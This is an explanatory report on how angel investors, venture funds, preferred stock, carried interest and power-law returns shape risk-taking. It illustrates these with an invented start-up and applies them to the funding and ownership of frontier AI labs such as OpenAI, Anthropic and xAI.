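# Venture capital and angel funding of frontier AI: how it shapes risk-taking

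## How angels, venture funds and stock markets finance a company

Venture capital is money that specialised investors put into young, risky companies in exchange for part of the ownership. It paid for much of the early growth of the frontier AI labs, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Building such a model costs a great deal before any customer pays for it, so a lab has to raise money from outsiders. It usually raises money first from a few wealthy individuals, then from venture funds, and later from large corporations, state-owned funds and, for two labs in 2026, the stock market.

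People disagree about whether this money makes the labs take more risk than they should. Some credit investors with paying for experiments that nobody else would fund. Others think investors push founders to take risks that the public bears. Still others doubt that investors matter much compared with the founders' own ambitions and their rivalry with one another. Each view depends on claims about how the financing works.

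In the 1960s, the financier Arthur Rock and a partner raised a little over $3 million from thirty wealthy individuals through a private partnership, a form that escaped most of the rules binding public investment companies and that venture funds still use (Pollman, *Adventure Capital*, 2024). The industry stayed small until 1979, when the US Department of Labor decided that pension managers could prudently put part of their money into risky investments of this kind. New commitments to venture funds were $100–200 million a year in the 1970s and passed $4 billion a year in the 1980s.

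### One company, from first cheque to stock market

Saltmarsh AI is an invented company owned entirely by its two founders, who have no money to rent computers. An angel investor, meaning a person who invests their own money in a very young company, pays $500,000 for newly created shares that make up a tenth of the business. At that price, the company is worth $5 million on paper. This is its post-money valuation, the value that a funding round puts on the whole company, including the new money. The pre-money valuation excludes the new money, so it is $4.5 million.

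In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Adding the two gives a post-money valuation of $840 billion, so the new investors were buying about 13% of the company.

A year after the angel's cheque, Saltmarsh has a small model that works. A venture fund pays $4 million for a fifth of the company in a seed round, and the company sets aside another tenth for employees. Each earlier shareholder's percentage shrinks to 70% of what it was, so the founders drop from 90% to 63%. This is called dilution. Later rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on, dilute earlier shareholders in the same way. The last step is an initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange.

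| Step | Year | Who pays | New money | Post-money valuation | Founders' share | Value of founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel | 0 | One individual | $0.5 million | $5 million | 90% | $4.5 million |
| Seed | 1 | Venture fund | $4 million | $20 million | 63% | $12.6 million |
| Series A | 3 | Second venture fund | $30 million | $150 million | 50.4% | $75.6 million |
| Series B | 5 | Larger venture fund | $200 million | $1 billion | 40.3% | $403 million |
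| IPO | 8 | The public | $1 billion | $10 billion | 36.3% | $3.6 billion |

The founders' stake becomes more valuable at every step, even as it shrinks, because the valuation rises faster than their percentage falls. They haven't sold any shares. In each round the company creates new shares and keeps the cash to spend on chips and salaries. In an IPO, existing holders can also sell their shares alongside the company's new ones. The prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers both kinds of sale, and Anthropic receives nothing from the shares sold by existing holders.

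The angel's $500,000 cheque ends up as a 4% stake, worth about $403 million, in a $10 billion company. Saltmarsh is very lucky, since most start-ups never get near the bottom row of the table. Investors count on power-law returns, in which one or two investments produce most of a fund's gains.

### Where a venture fund's money comes from

The $4 million in Saltmarsh's seed round came from a venture fund, a pool of other people's money that a venture firm invests in a portfolio of young private companies. The people and institutions who supply the money are called limited partners. These typically include pension funds, university endowments and insurance companies, and Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, add state-owned funds from around the world. Limited partners take no part in running the fund. The venture firm, as general partner, picks the companies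 and often sits on their boards.

The managers usually charge 2% of the fund each year for this work, plus 20% of the profits, which is called carried interest. A $100 million fund, a little above the $80 million that Lerner and Nanda give as the median for 2019, would pay $20 million in fees over ten years at a flat 2%, leaving $80 million to invest. Many funds lower the fee in later years. If the portfolio eventually brings in $300 million, the limited partners first get their $100 million back. The managers then take $40 million of the $200 million profit, and the limited partners keep the other $160 million.

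If the portfolio instead brings in only $60 million, the limited partners lose $40 million. The managers lose whatever they put in themselves, usually a small sum, but keep the $20 million in fees. Their payoff is convex, meaning that it rises with large gains but does not fall equally with large losses, and this gives them a reason to favor risk.

The fund's contract also sets a deadline. It usually runs for ten years, sometimes with an extension of a year or two, and by the end the managers have to return money to the limited partners. A pension fund can't pay its pensioners with shares in a private company, so the venture fund needs an exit, a way of turning its shares into cash. The two good exits are selling the start-up to another company and taking it public. If the fund that backed Saltmarsh was three years old at the seed round, it was ten at the IPO, when its contract would usually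 end.

Lerner and Nanda argue that this deadline draws venture investors towards businesses whose prospects become clear quickly, especially software, and away from fields such as new materials and clean energy. The deadline also affects how fast a company has to move once it has taken the money. Pollman quotes a venture capitalist who described venture capital as "jet fuel".

Pollman cites an estimate that a start-up is thirty times as likely to be sold to another company as to go public. The United States averaged 310 IPOs a year between 1980 and 2000 but only 99 a year from 2001 to 2012. Companies now tend to be older and much larger when they go public.

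### Preferred stock

Saltmarsh's founders and employees hold common stock, the ordinary kind of share, and to keep the example simple, the angel does too. The venture funds hold preferred stock. If somebody buys the company, the funds can either get their money back before common stockholders get anything or swap their preferred shares for common ones and take their percentage of the proceeds. They choose whichever pays more, so they take their money back when the price is low and swap when it is high.

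Just after Series B, the funds have invested a total of $234 million ($4 million, $30 million and $200 million). They own 48.8% of the company, the founders own 40.3%, and the angel and the employees own the rest.

In the low sale, a buyer pays $240 million. The funds take back their $234 million, which leaves $6 million for all the common shares. The founders get about $4.7 million of that, whereas a split by ownership percentage would have given them nearly $97 million. At any price under $234 million, they would have received nothing.

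In the high sale, a buyer pays $2 billion. The Series B fund can take back its $200 million or convert to common stock and receive a fifth of the price, $400 million, so it converts. The other funds also convert. Every owner then receives a share of the price equal to its stake in the company, and the founders collect about $806 million.

The Series B fund's choice changes at a price of exactly $1 billion, the post-money valuation of its own round. That valuation overstates what the company is worth because it multiplies the price of a share that has a money-back claim by the total number of shares, including common shares, which have no such claim. Employees who use it to value their shares usually overvalue them.

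Preferred and common shareholders can disagree about whether to accept a middling offer for the company. In the 2013 *Trados* case, a court in Delaware, where most American start-ups incorporate, held that directors owe their duty to the common shareholders, who are paid last. Pollman notes that some scholars have criticised the ruling because it can lead to sales that leave the owners as a whole worse off. An IPO mostly removes the conflict, since preferred shares normally convert to common stock at that point.

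### Paying in stages

Saltmarsh raised its $234 million in successive rounds, each of which depended on what the company had achieved with the last. This is called staged financing. An investor in one round gets a chance to join the next but doesn't have to, and the contract often states this right. Saltmarsh's seed fund owned 20% before Series A, so a typical clause would let it buy 20% of that round for $6 million and keep its stake at 20%. If it didn't invest, its stake would fall to 16%.

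Being able to stop funding a company after the seed round can save an investor a lot of money. Suppose ten companies look like Saltmarsh at the seed stage and only one has a method that works. An investor who committed $34 million to each at the outset, enough for the seed round and Series A, would spend $340 million to find it. Investing $4 million in each, and then $30 million more in the one that succeeds, costs $70 million. This assumes that $4 million is enough to identify the good company. In software it often is, but it may not be for a lab that has to train a very large model before anyone can see whether its idea works.

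This arrangement exposes founders to what economists call financing risk. Even a company that has done everything right can run out of cash if investors lose confidence between rounds. The risk is greatest for small early-stage funds, which according to Lerner and Nanda often lack the money to carry a company to a good exit and have to hope that larger investors will step in.

Large backers of AI labs also invest in stages, with conditions agreed beforehand. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion up front and $30 billion dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026). Unlike investors in an ordinary venture round, Google is committed to a later payment if Anthropic meets the terms.

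### Other suppliers of capital

Venture funds have never been the only source of money for start-ups, and they often supply less than half of it in later rounds. Lerner and Nanda cite an estimate that between 2014 and 2016 over three-quarters of late-stage funding for venture-backed companies came from other kinds of investor. Some were mutual funds and hedge funds, which until then had mostly bought public shares. Others were strategic investors, companies that invest partly for business reasons, such as selling the start-up chips or cloud computing. Amazon and Google are strategic investors in Anthropic, and Nvidia is one in OpenAI. State-owned funds invest a country's savings or oil revenue, either directly or through another fund. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, for example, supplied $45 billion of the first $93 billion of SoftBank's Vision Fund in 2017. Lenders receive interest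 and repayment instead of ownership, and if the company fails they must be repaid before shareholders receive anything. The chip company Broadcom is a lender to Anthropic. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the interest on Broadcom's notes is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. Public shareholders are whoever buys the stock after an IPO.

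A single funding round can include most of these kinds of investors. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank anchored a round that OpenAI announced in 2026. Other investors included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Abu Dhabi state-backed investor MGX and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price, which mainly manages mutual funds and retirement money.

### Private shares and public shares

American law has different rules for private and public shares. A private company may sell shares only under exemptions from the usual registration rules. In practice, its buyers are institutions, its own employees and "accredited" investors, who are people above a set level of income or wealth. About 13% of US households now qualify as accredited, up from 2% in 1983, according to a count that Pollman cites. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy public shares. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO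 for ordinary individuals, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

Many people will own such shares without having picked them, because index funds buy whatever is in the index they follow. After SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, went public in June 2026, funds tracking one family of indexes had ten trading days to buy its shares, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026).

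A company and a few investors negotiate the price of a private share, which then stays fixed until the next round, which may be a year or more later, while the price of a public share changes throughout the trading day. Anthropic sold its IPO shares at $83 each on Nasdaq. The first trade, on 19 November 2026, was at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), although nothing about the company had changed during the day.

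A private company shows its accounts to its investors and few others. A public company must publish audited results every year, report each quarter and describe the risks it faces, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Outsiders learned the interest rate on the Broadcom notes and the 12% ceiling on Amazon's stake because Anthropic had to file its important contracts with the regulator before the IPO.

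Public shares are also far easier to sell. An owner of Anthropic stock can sell it in seconds, though early investors and employees usually have to wait some months after an IPO. An owner of private shares must find a permitted buyer and often needs the company's consent.

### Who owns the main labs

Google DeepMind is wholly owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose shares have traded publicly since Google's IPO in 2004. DeepMind began as a venture-backed start-up in London, and its early investors exited when Google bought it in 2014.

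xAI belongs to SpaceX, so anyone who wants a piece of the lab has to buy a piece of the rocket business too. Elon Musk held 48.4% of SpaceX after its IPO, a stake that Chowdhury (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, described in August, adding that by Musk's account some of the shares were still subject to conditions.

Anthropic is now a public company, but its shareholders have limited power over it. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board. Strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Google held about 14% of the company in June, according to Fortune.

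OpenAI is still private. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and can appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft owned about 27% after a restructuring in October 2025, according to The Decoder, and funding rounds in 2026 brought in new owners. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

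## How a few large winners and a share of profits reward risk

Saltmarsh's angel turned $500,000 into about $403 million, roughly 800 times the investment. Someone with a result like that could lose everything they put into hundreds more start-ups and still be rich. Venture funds also rely on a few large gains to cover many losses, which makes them willing to back companies that will probably fail. Carried interest, the managers' share of a fund's profits, gives them another reason to take risks.

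### How uneven the returns are

Horsley Bridge, an investment firm that is a limited partner in many venture funds, recorded just over 7,000 investments that those funds made between 1985 and 2014. About half returned less than they cost. *In praise of failure* (Evans) reports that about 6% returned at least ten times their cost and produced roughly 60% of total returns. *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) adds that this 6% received only 4.5% of the money invested.

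Suppose the 7,000 investments together doubled their money. For every $100 invested, the $4.50 that went into the big winners would have returned $120, and the other $95.50 would have returned only $80. The investments outside the top 6% would have lost money as a group, as they would at any overall return below about 2.4 times the amount invested.

In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied every American start-up in a commercial database that raised its first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, and the 6% that returned more than five times their cost accounted for about half of the gross return. The economists had to estimate many missing sale prices, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions. Returns can be even more concentrated within a single fund. Kleiner Perkins, a Californian venture firm, made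 17 investments from its first fund, which raised $7 million in 1972. Two of them, the computer maker Tandem and the biotechnology company Genentech, brought in 90% of the fund's returns, according to *Venture capital is not even a home run business* (2016).

Investors would fund only the winners if they could identify them in advance. Kerr and colleagues tested how well investors can do this, using the records of one successful venture firm whose partners had scored each start-up when they first invested in it. The correlation between a start-up's score and its eventual return was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The partners could barely tell which of the start-ups they funded would succeed, but they may still have been good at turning down bad ones, which the test didn't cover.

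The best funds in the Horsley Bridge records lost money on more of their investments than merely good funds did. Dixon calls this the "Babe Ruth effect", after the baseball player who struck out often but also hit many home runs. The worst funds also lost money often, so a limited partner can't tell from a high failure rate whether a fund is very good or very bad.

### The power-law formula

A power law is a rule for how quickly large results become rare. If m is the smallest result that the rule covers, the chance that an investment returns more than x times its cost is

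P(return > x) = (m / x)^α

for any x above m. The exponent α (alpha) sets how fast the chance shrinks. When α is 2, a result ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. When α is 1, it is only ten times as rare. The average result is m × α / (α − 1), as long as α is above 1. With m set to 1, the formulas give:

| Exponent α | Average result | Chance of a result above 100 | Share of all proceeds that comes from results above 100 |
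|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 1 in 250 | 40% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 160 | 63% |

As the exponent falls towards 1, the average return rises, and a growing share of it comes from very rare results. At 1 or below, there is no finite average. However many investments one counts, another winner eventually appears that is large enough to pull the average higher.

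If returns follow a power law with an exponent of 1.2, the most successful 1 in 250 investments produce 40% of all proceeds, and a fund that makes 20 investments has only an 8% chance of holding at least one of them. Most funds will therefore do worse than the average of all funds, and a few will do far better.

Evans's figures allow a rough estimate of the power-law exponent, α. Under a power law, results above ten times cost should average 10 × α / (α − 1) times cost. They averaged 26.7 times cost in funds that returned three to five times their money, which implies an α of about 1.6, and 64.3 times cost in funds that returned more than five times, which implies about 1.2. The gap between the two groups probably overstates any difference in skill, since a single very large win can put a fund in the top group.

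How well a power law fits is open to dispute. At best, it describes only the upper end of the outcomes. In a pure power law where 6% of investments return over ten times their cost and make 60% of the proceeds, the smallest return would about equal the investment's cost, so nobody would lose money, but half of the real investments did. Even at the upper end, other curves fit almost as well. One is the lognormal, which arises when many random factors multiply together and always has a finite average. The curves differ mainly in the very largest results, and there are too few of those to show which curve fits best.

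The records may also be unrepresentative, because Horsley Bridge chose which funds to invest in. *Some more data on Venture outcomes* (Levine, 2014) uses another limited partner's records of more than 3,000 companies, which that investor judged to be skewed towards better funds. A weaker set of funds would probably show fewer big wins.

The investment adviser Cambridge Associates disputes that so few companies matter. Its *Venture Capital Disrupts Itself* analyzes the largest venture gains of each year up to 2012 and finds that the deals outside each year's top ten still returned more than 4.6 times their cost in every year old enough to judge. This is good evidence that a fund can do well without owning the most famous company of its year, but weak evidence against the concentration of returns in general, because every deal in the sample was one of the hundred best of its year.

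### Twenty bets against one

In a simplified example, a $100 million fund with no fees invests $5 million in each of 20 companies. Each company has a 5% chance of returning 60 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing.

One success brings in $300 million, three times the size of the fund, even if the other 19 companies fail. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the fund has a 64% chance of at least one success. It has a 26% chance of two or more, which would return at least six times its money. Each founder has a 5% chance of success.

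The limited partners are even safer. A pension fund that holds ten such funds has a stake in 200 companies, and the chance that all of them fail is less than 1 in 25,000. This calculation assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful if they all sell AI, since a collapse in demand would hurt them all. If the 20 companies in a fund always succeeded or failed together, the fund's chance of a success would be 5%, the same as the founder's.

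Real outcomes are less all-or-nothing than this. Wilson (2010), a venture investor, argues in *For startups, there’s more than just hits and misses* that returns run along a curve from total busts through modest results to huge wins. Modest wins improve a founder's chance of making some money, but they do little for a fund whose profit depends on its top few investments.

The fund and the founder can rank two plans differently. Suppose the fund's $5 million bought a fifth of the company, and the founder owns 60%. The bold plan is the one above, with a 5% chance that the company is worth $1.5 billion. Under a cautious plan, the company has a 50% chance of being worth $100 million and is otherwise worth nothing.

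| | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 50% |
| Founder's payout if it succeeds | $900 million | $60 million |
| Founder's expected payout | $45 million | $30 million |
| Fund's expected return if all 20 companies choose it | 3 times | 2 times |

The bold plan has the higher expected value for everybody, but many sensible founders would take an even chance of $60 million over a one-in-twenty chance of $900 million. They get only one try, and the first $60 million would change their lives far more than the next $840 million. The fund makes 20 such bets and would prefer the bold plan in all of them. Broughman and Wansley (2023) base the theory of venture capital in *Risk-Seeking Governance* on this difference. Founders put most of their money and working lives into one company and can't spread the risk, while venture investors and the institutions behind them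 can. The two law professors argue that investors therefore strike an implicit bargain that pays founders to gamble.

The argument fits a young start-up better than it fits the founders of a successful lab. Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Almost all their wealth is in one company, and when the shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, each founder lost about $2 billion on paper. But each stake was worth about $20 billion at the IPO price, and a founder who lost nine-tenths of that would still have $2 billion. Fear of personal ruin, which makes an early founder cautious, now has little influence on their choices.

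Investors can also spread their money more thinly. If the same fund backed 100 companies with $1 million each, its chance of at least one success would be over 99%, although each success would bring in only $60 million. Carta's *VCs should make more bets* describes a model of a $40 million fund that backs either 20 companies or 100. The larger portfolio did better at every level of performance except among roughly the top 5% of funds. That result depends on many assumptions about dilution and sale prices, and the post's author was not fully persuaded by it. The many firms that believe they belong in the top 5% have a reason to make fewer, larger investments.

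### Carried interest as an option

So far the bold plan has also been better on average, but carried interest, the managers' share of profits, can make them prefer a gamble that is worse on average.

A call option is a contract that lets its holder buy something later at a fixed price without obliging them to. If the market price rises above the fixed price, the holder profits from the difference. Otherwise, they can choose not to buy. Carried interest pays off in the same way, and in a $100 million fund the fixed price is $100 million.

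Suppose a fund near the end of its life is worth exactly the $100 million its limited partners invested. If the managers sell everything now, the limited partners get their money back and the managers earn no carried interest. The managers could instead stake the whole fund on a gamble with a 25% chance of reaching $300 million and a 75% chance of losing everything.

| | Sell now | Expected result of the gamble |
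|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $100 million | $75 million |
| Managers' carried interest | $0 | $10 million |
| Limited partners' share | $100 million | $65 million |

The managers' expected gain from the gamble is $10 million, a quarter of the $40 million they would collect if it succeeded. The gamble has an expected loss of $25 million overall. The limited partners' expected loss is $35 million because it also covers the $10 million expected gain of the managers, who made the decision.

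Managers have the strongest incentive to take bad gambles when their fund is worth no more than it cost, and almost none when it is worth many times its cost. An ordinary owner offered a gamble that would either triple their money or lose it all should want at least a 33% chance of tripling it. Managers whose fund is worth exactly what it cost would accept any chance at all, because they have no carried interest to lose. They would need a 25% chance if the fund were worth three times its cost, and 31% if it were worth ten times its cost.

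Preferred stock also gives founders an option. Suppose Saltmarsh can either accept the $240 million offer or carry on, with a 10% chance of a $2 billion sale and a 90% chance of ending with nothing. Carrying on has an expected value of $200 million, so the owners as a whole should sell. But the founders would get $4.7 million from accepting the offer, while carrying on would give them a 10% chance of $806 million, worth about $81 million on average, so they should want to carry on. The venture funds, as owners, should prefer to sell, because they would get $234 million from the offer and an expected $98 million from carrying on.

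The managers of those funds may see it differently. If Saltmarsh were the Series B fund's only investment, a sale would return exactly its $200 million and earn the managers nothing. Carrying on would give them a 10% chance of receiving a fifth of a $200 million profit, or $4 million on average. A real fund has other holdings, and its managers would weigh Saltmarsh alongside them, so the effect would usually be weaker. But the example shows that "investors" can include two groups who disagree, the institutions that supply the money and the managers who vote the shares.

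### What holds managers back

Managers who lose everything on a desperate gamble will struggle to raise another fund, and would probably forgo the $20 million in fees that a new $100 million fund would bring them. Suppose they were certain to raise the new fund after tripling the old one and could never raise it after losing the old one. The gamble above would then be worth $10 million in expected carried interest plus a 25% chance of the $20 million in fees, or $15 million in total. Selling now would be worth more only if managers who merely return the money have a better than 75% chance of raising another fund. Limited partners are not usually eager to reinvest with managers who took ten years to return their money, so the prospect of another fund restrains managers less than it first appears to.

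A good reputation also brings a venture firm better companies. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2017), each additional IPO among a firm's first five investments predicted a 13% higher IPO rate among its later ones. Nanda and colleagues attribute this lasting advantage mainly to early success giving firms access to better deals. A firm with this advantage has a lot to lose from a scandal or a collapse. However, the study measured IPOs, which can result from luck as well as care. A new firm may also reasonably decide that one spectacular win is the quickest way to build a reputation.

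The managers' own money in the fund is usually too little to matter much here. Managers who supplied $1 million of the $100 million would expect the gamble to lose them $250,000 of their own money but add almost $10 million to their carried interest. If they paid no carried interest on their own money, they would have to supply nearly 29% of the fund before they expected to lose by gambling.

Limited partners often write protections into the contract, such as a cap on how much of the fund can go into one company, which makes it hard to stake the whole fund at once, or a clawback, which makes managers hand back carried interest if later losses wipe out the profit. A clawback has no effect until the fund has paid some carried interest. The most obvious obstacle may be that a venture fund normally owns a minority of each company and can't gamble with it unless the founders and other shareholders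 agree.

### Early and late entry at today's prices

Anthropic's early backers got the kind of large win that venture funds depend on. The Next Web's *Anthropic IPO prices today as early VCs line up 10x returns* (2026) named Spark Capital, Factorial Funds, Sound Ventures and Menlo Ventures as firms whose stakes would be worth over ten times what they invested, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026) reported that Menlo and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of stock at the IPO price. Dina adds that the venture firm Bessemer had warned in an April 2024 memo that it could lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets. Bessemer's stake is now worth about $10 billion.

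A single large winner can more than repay a fund's investors. In March 2025, Notable Capital, which mostly backs very young companies, put about a tenth of the American part of one fund into Anthropic at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion. It has made roughly 15 times its money, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026). That investment alone is worth about one and a half times all the money in that part of the fund, so the limited partners would come out ahead even if every other company in it failed.

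The same calculation gives a very different result for investors who came in later. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Six months later, after its second day of trading, the company was worth $1.6 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees could still claim.

| Entry | Company's value at entry | Value needed for a tenfold return, before dilution | Value on 20 November 2026 relative to entry |
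|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 round | $61.5 billion | $615 billion | 26 times |
| May 2026 round | $965 billion | $9.65 trillion | 1.7 times |
| IPO, November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | About $15 trillion | 1.1 times |

Before dilution, an investor from the May round needs Anthropic to be worth nearly $10 trillion, about six times its November value, for a tenfold return. Only six American companies were worth more than Anthropic in November, according to Dina. Notable's investment gained 15-fold while the company's value rose about 24-fold, so dilution appears to have reduced its stake by nearly two-fifths in 20 months. This estimate is approximate because published valuations do not all count unissued shares in the same way. If the May investors suffered the same dilution, they would need a company worth close to $16 trillion.

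So a late investor can't plan on one giant win to pay for a string of failures. An investor who gets either 60 times their money or nothing breaks even by being right once in 60 tries, while one who gets either three times their money or nothing has to be right once in three. For the May investors to triple their money, before dilution, the company would have to be worth about $2.9 trillion. But they took a much smaller chance of losing everything, because the company already had run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of more than $47 billion.

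Early and late investors want different things from a lab. For an early backer who pays a low price, a bold research plan that will probably fail can still be a good bet. Someone who has just invested at a $965 billion valuation has a lot to lose and should dislike gambles that could destroy that value. But that valuation was also about 20 times the company's run-rate revenue, which makes sense only if sales keep growing fast. A late investor can lose a lot of money if the lab slows down, even if nothing goes wrong, and so may oppose both wild experiments and long pauses.

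The same firm can hold both an early stake and a late one. Lightspeed had already put more than $3.5 billion into Anthropic and was one of several early backers that planned to buy more shares in the IPO, The Next Web reported. It may have done so from a newer fund with its own limited partners and carried interest. Managers with a tenfold gain stand to lose billions of dollars of carried interest if the company collapses, so they should be nearly as careful as ordinary owners. Managers who bought close to today's price have hardly any carried interest to lose, so they have a stronger incentive to take a bad gamble. Many late investors don't earn carried interest. A state-owned fund that invests directly bears its own losses, and the managers of an ordinary mutual fund usually earn a flat fee whatever the lab does.

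## The case for venture money: it pays for experiments others refuse

Economists who defend venture capital agree that it rewards risk, and they think this is its main use. Kerr and colleagues, who showed how poorly one venture firm's scores predicted its returns, start from a distinction that Frank Knight drew in 1921. A roulette player can calculate the odds, but someone deciding whether to fund a new technology can't, and may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. They have to spend some money to find out whether the idea is any good.

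In 1999 the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google. Its founders were students, and Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated the search business. Bessemer, which much later backed Anthropic, turned Google down. One of its partners, invited to meet the founders in the garage where they worked, reportedly asked how he could leave the house without going near it. By 2005 Sequoia's stake was worth over $4 billion, about 320 times its investment.

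If good investors regularly miss the best companies, an economy needs many investors who decide independently and can tolerate many failures. Kerr and colleagues therefore advise governments against picking companies to support. Politicians are unlikely to choose better than experienced venture firms, and they find it harder to stop funding the companies they choose.

### How a test makes a losing project worth funding

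Paying in stages saved money for an investor choosing among ten companies like Saltmarsh. It can also make a project worth funding when it would otherwise lose money on average. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) describes a hypothetical start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is $10 million, less than it costs, so nobody should fund it.

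Now suppose the founders can run a test first, perhaps by building a prototype. The test has a 10% chance of a good result. After a good result the company has a 10% chance of success, and after a bad one it has none, so its overall chance is still 1%. But an investor who has seen a good result can pay $11 million for a 10% chance of $1 billion, which is worth $100 million. That is a gain of $89 million. Before the test, a 10% chance of that gain is worth $8.9 million, so the investor should be willing to pay up to that amount for the test.

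If the test costs $5 million, the three ways of funding the company compare as follows:

| | No test | Test, then stop if the result is bad | Test, then carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected spending | $11 million | $6.1 million | $16 million |
| Expected proceeds | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected profit | –$1 million | $3.9 million | –$6 million |

The proceeds are the same in every column, so all the profit comes from the $11 million that the investor doesn't spend in nine cases out of ten.

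In general, a test is worth its price X when

X < p × (q × V − Y)

where p is the chance of a good result, q is the chance of success after one, V is the value of success and Y is the cost of the second stage. A cheaper test therefore allows a much more expensive project. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's example, cutting the price of the test from $8.9 million to $5.5 million raises the affordable second stage from $11 million to $45 million.

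The test also has to be informative, because a result that doesn't change the investor's estimate of the chance of success is worth nothing. Suppose the test gave a good result half the time, and a good result meant only a 2% chance of success. The overall chance would still be 1%, but the test would be worth at most $4.5 million.

### Why a bank or a large company would refuse

A bank that lent the founders $5 million for the test would lose all of it nine times out of ten. To break even, it would have to collect $50 million, or 900% interest, from the one borrower in ten whose test worked. A loan on those terms is effectively a share of the company. Ordinary lenders bear the full loss when a company fails but earn only interest however well it does, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect them to avoid companies like this one.

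A large company could pay for the test out of its profits and keep the whole $1 billion, but it has trouble stopping projects. The managers in charge have careers tied to the project, the parent company can always find a little more money, and a slightly disappointing result is open to interpretation. A board that expects to end up in the last column of the table is right to refuse at the start. Kerr and colleagues use this to explain why large companies tend to be better at improving existing products than at radical inventions, though they allow for exceptions.

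Venture funds have some protection against the same mistake. Each round usually brings in a new investor who has no stake in the earlier decisions and has to agree on a price. But founders dislike being shut down, and investors compete for founders. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf quote the manifesto of Founders Fund, a Californian venture firm, which advertised that it had never removed a founder. In their model, an investor who promises to be patient with bad results chooses safer companies. Tolerance of failure can therefore reduce experimentation, because the profit from experiments depends on being able to stop funding them.

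### Larger AI models as tests

The growth of OpenAI's language models resembles a staged bet. The company's first GPT model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Each model needed far less computing power than the next, and OpenAI could judge each one within months. If GPT-2 had been no better than its predecessor, OpenAI could have stopped before paying for GPT-3.

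In January 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as they increased its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Results from small models were therefore a good guide to the errors of a larger one. Nobody could be sure that the curve would continue or that lower errors would lead to abilities people would pay for, so the next model was still an experiment.

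Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm was one of the first outside investors in OpenAI's for-profit company, has the attitude this argument recommends. Kerr and colleagues quote him as saying, "Our willingness to fail gives us the ability and opportunity to succeed." But the economists had venture funds in mind, and those paid for only a small part of these tests. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with pledges from wealthy individuals, and the largest single sum before GPT-3 was the $1 billion that Microsoft agreed to invest in 2019. The money still came from people and companies willing to back an unproven idea, which is the core of the argument.

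It's also doubtful that the big companies refused the experiment. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design that all the GPT models use, and in 2019 they trained a language model several times the size of GPT-2. Google was slower to release a chatbot to the public. This supports the claim that start-ups will release things that large companies hold back, which is different from the claim that only start-ups will pay to find out what works.

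### Labs funded before they had a product

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They said the company would build a safe superintelligence and nothing else, and that its business model kept its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Without a product, it raised $1 billion within three months and a reported $2 billion more in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

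Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, also before it had a product. In March 2026 AMI Labs, which the AI pioneer Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion to develop "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. LeCun has argued for years that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence. His lab is an experiment that the leading labs might not run, because it bets against the method behind their success.

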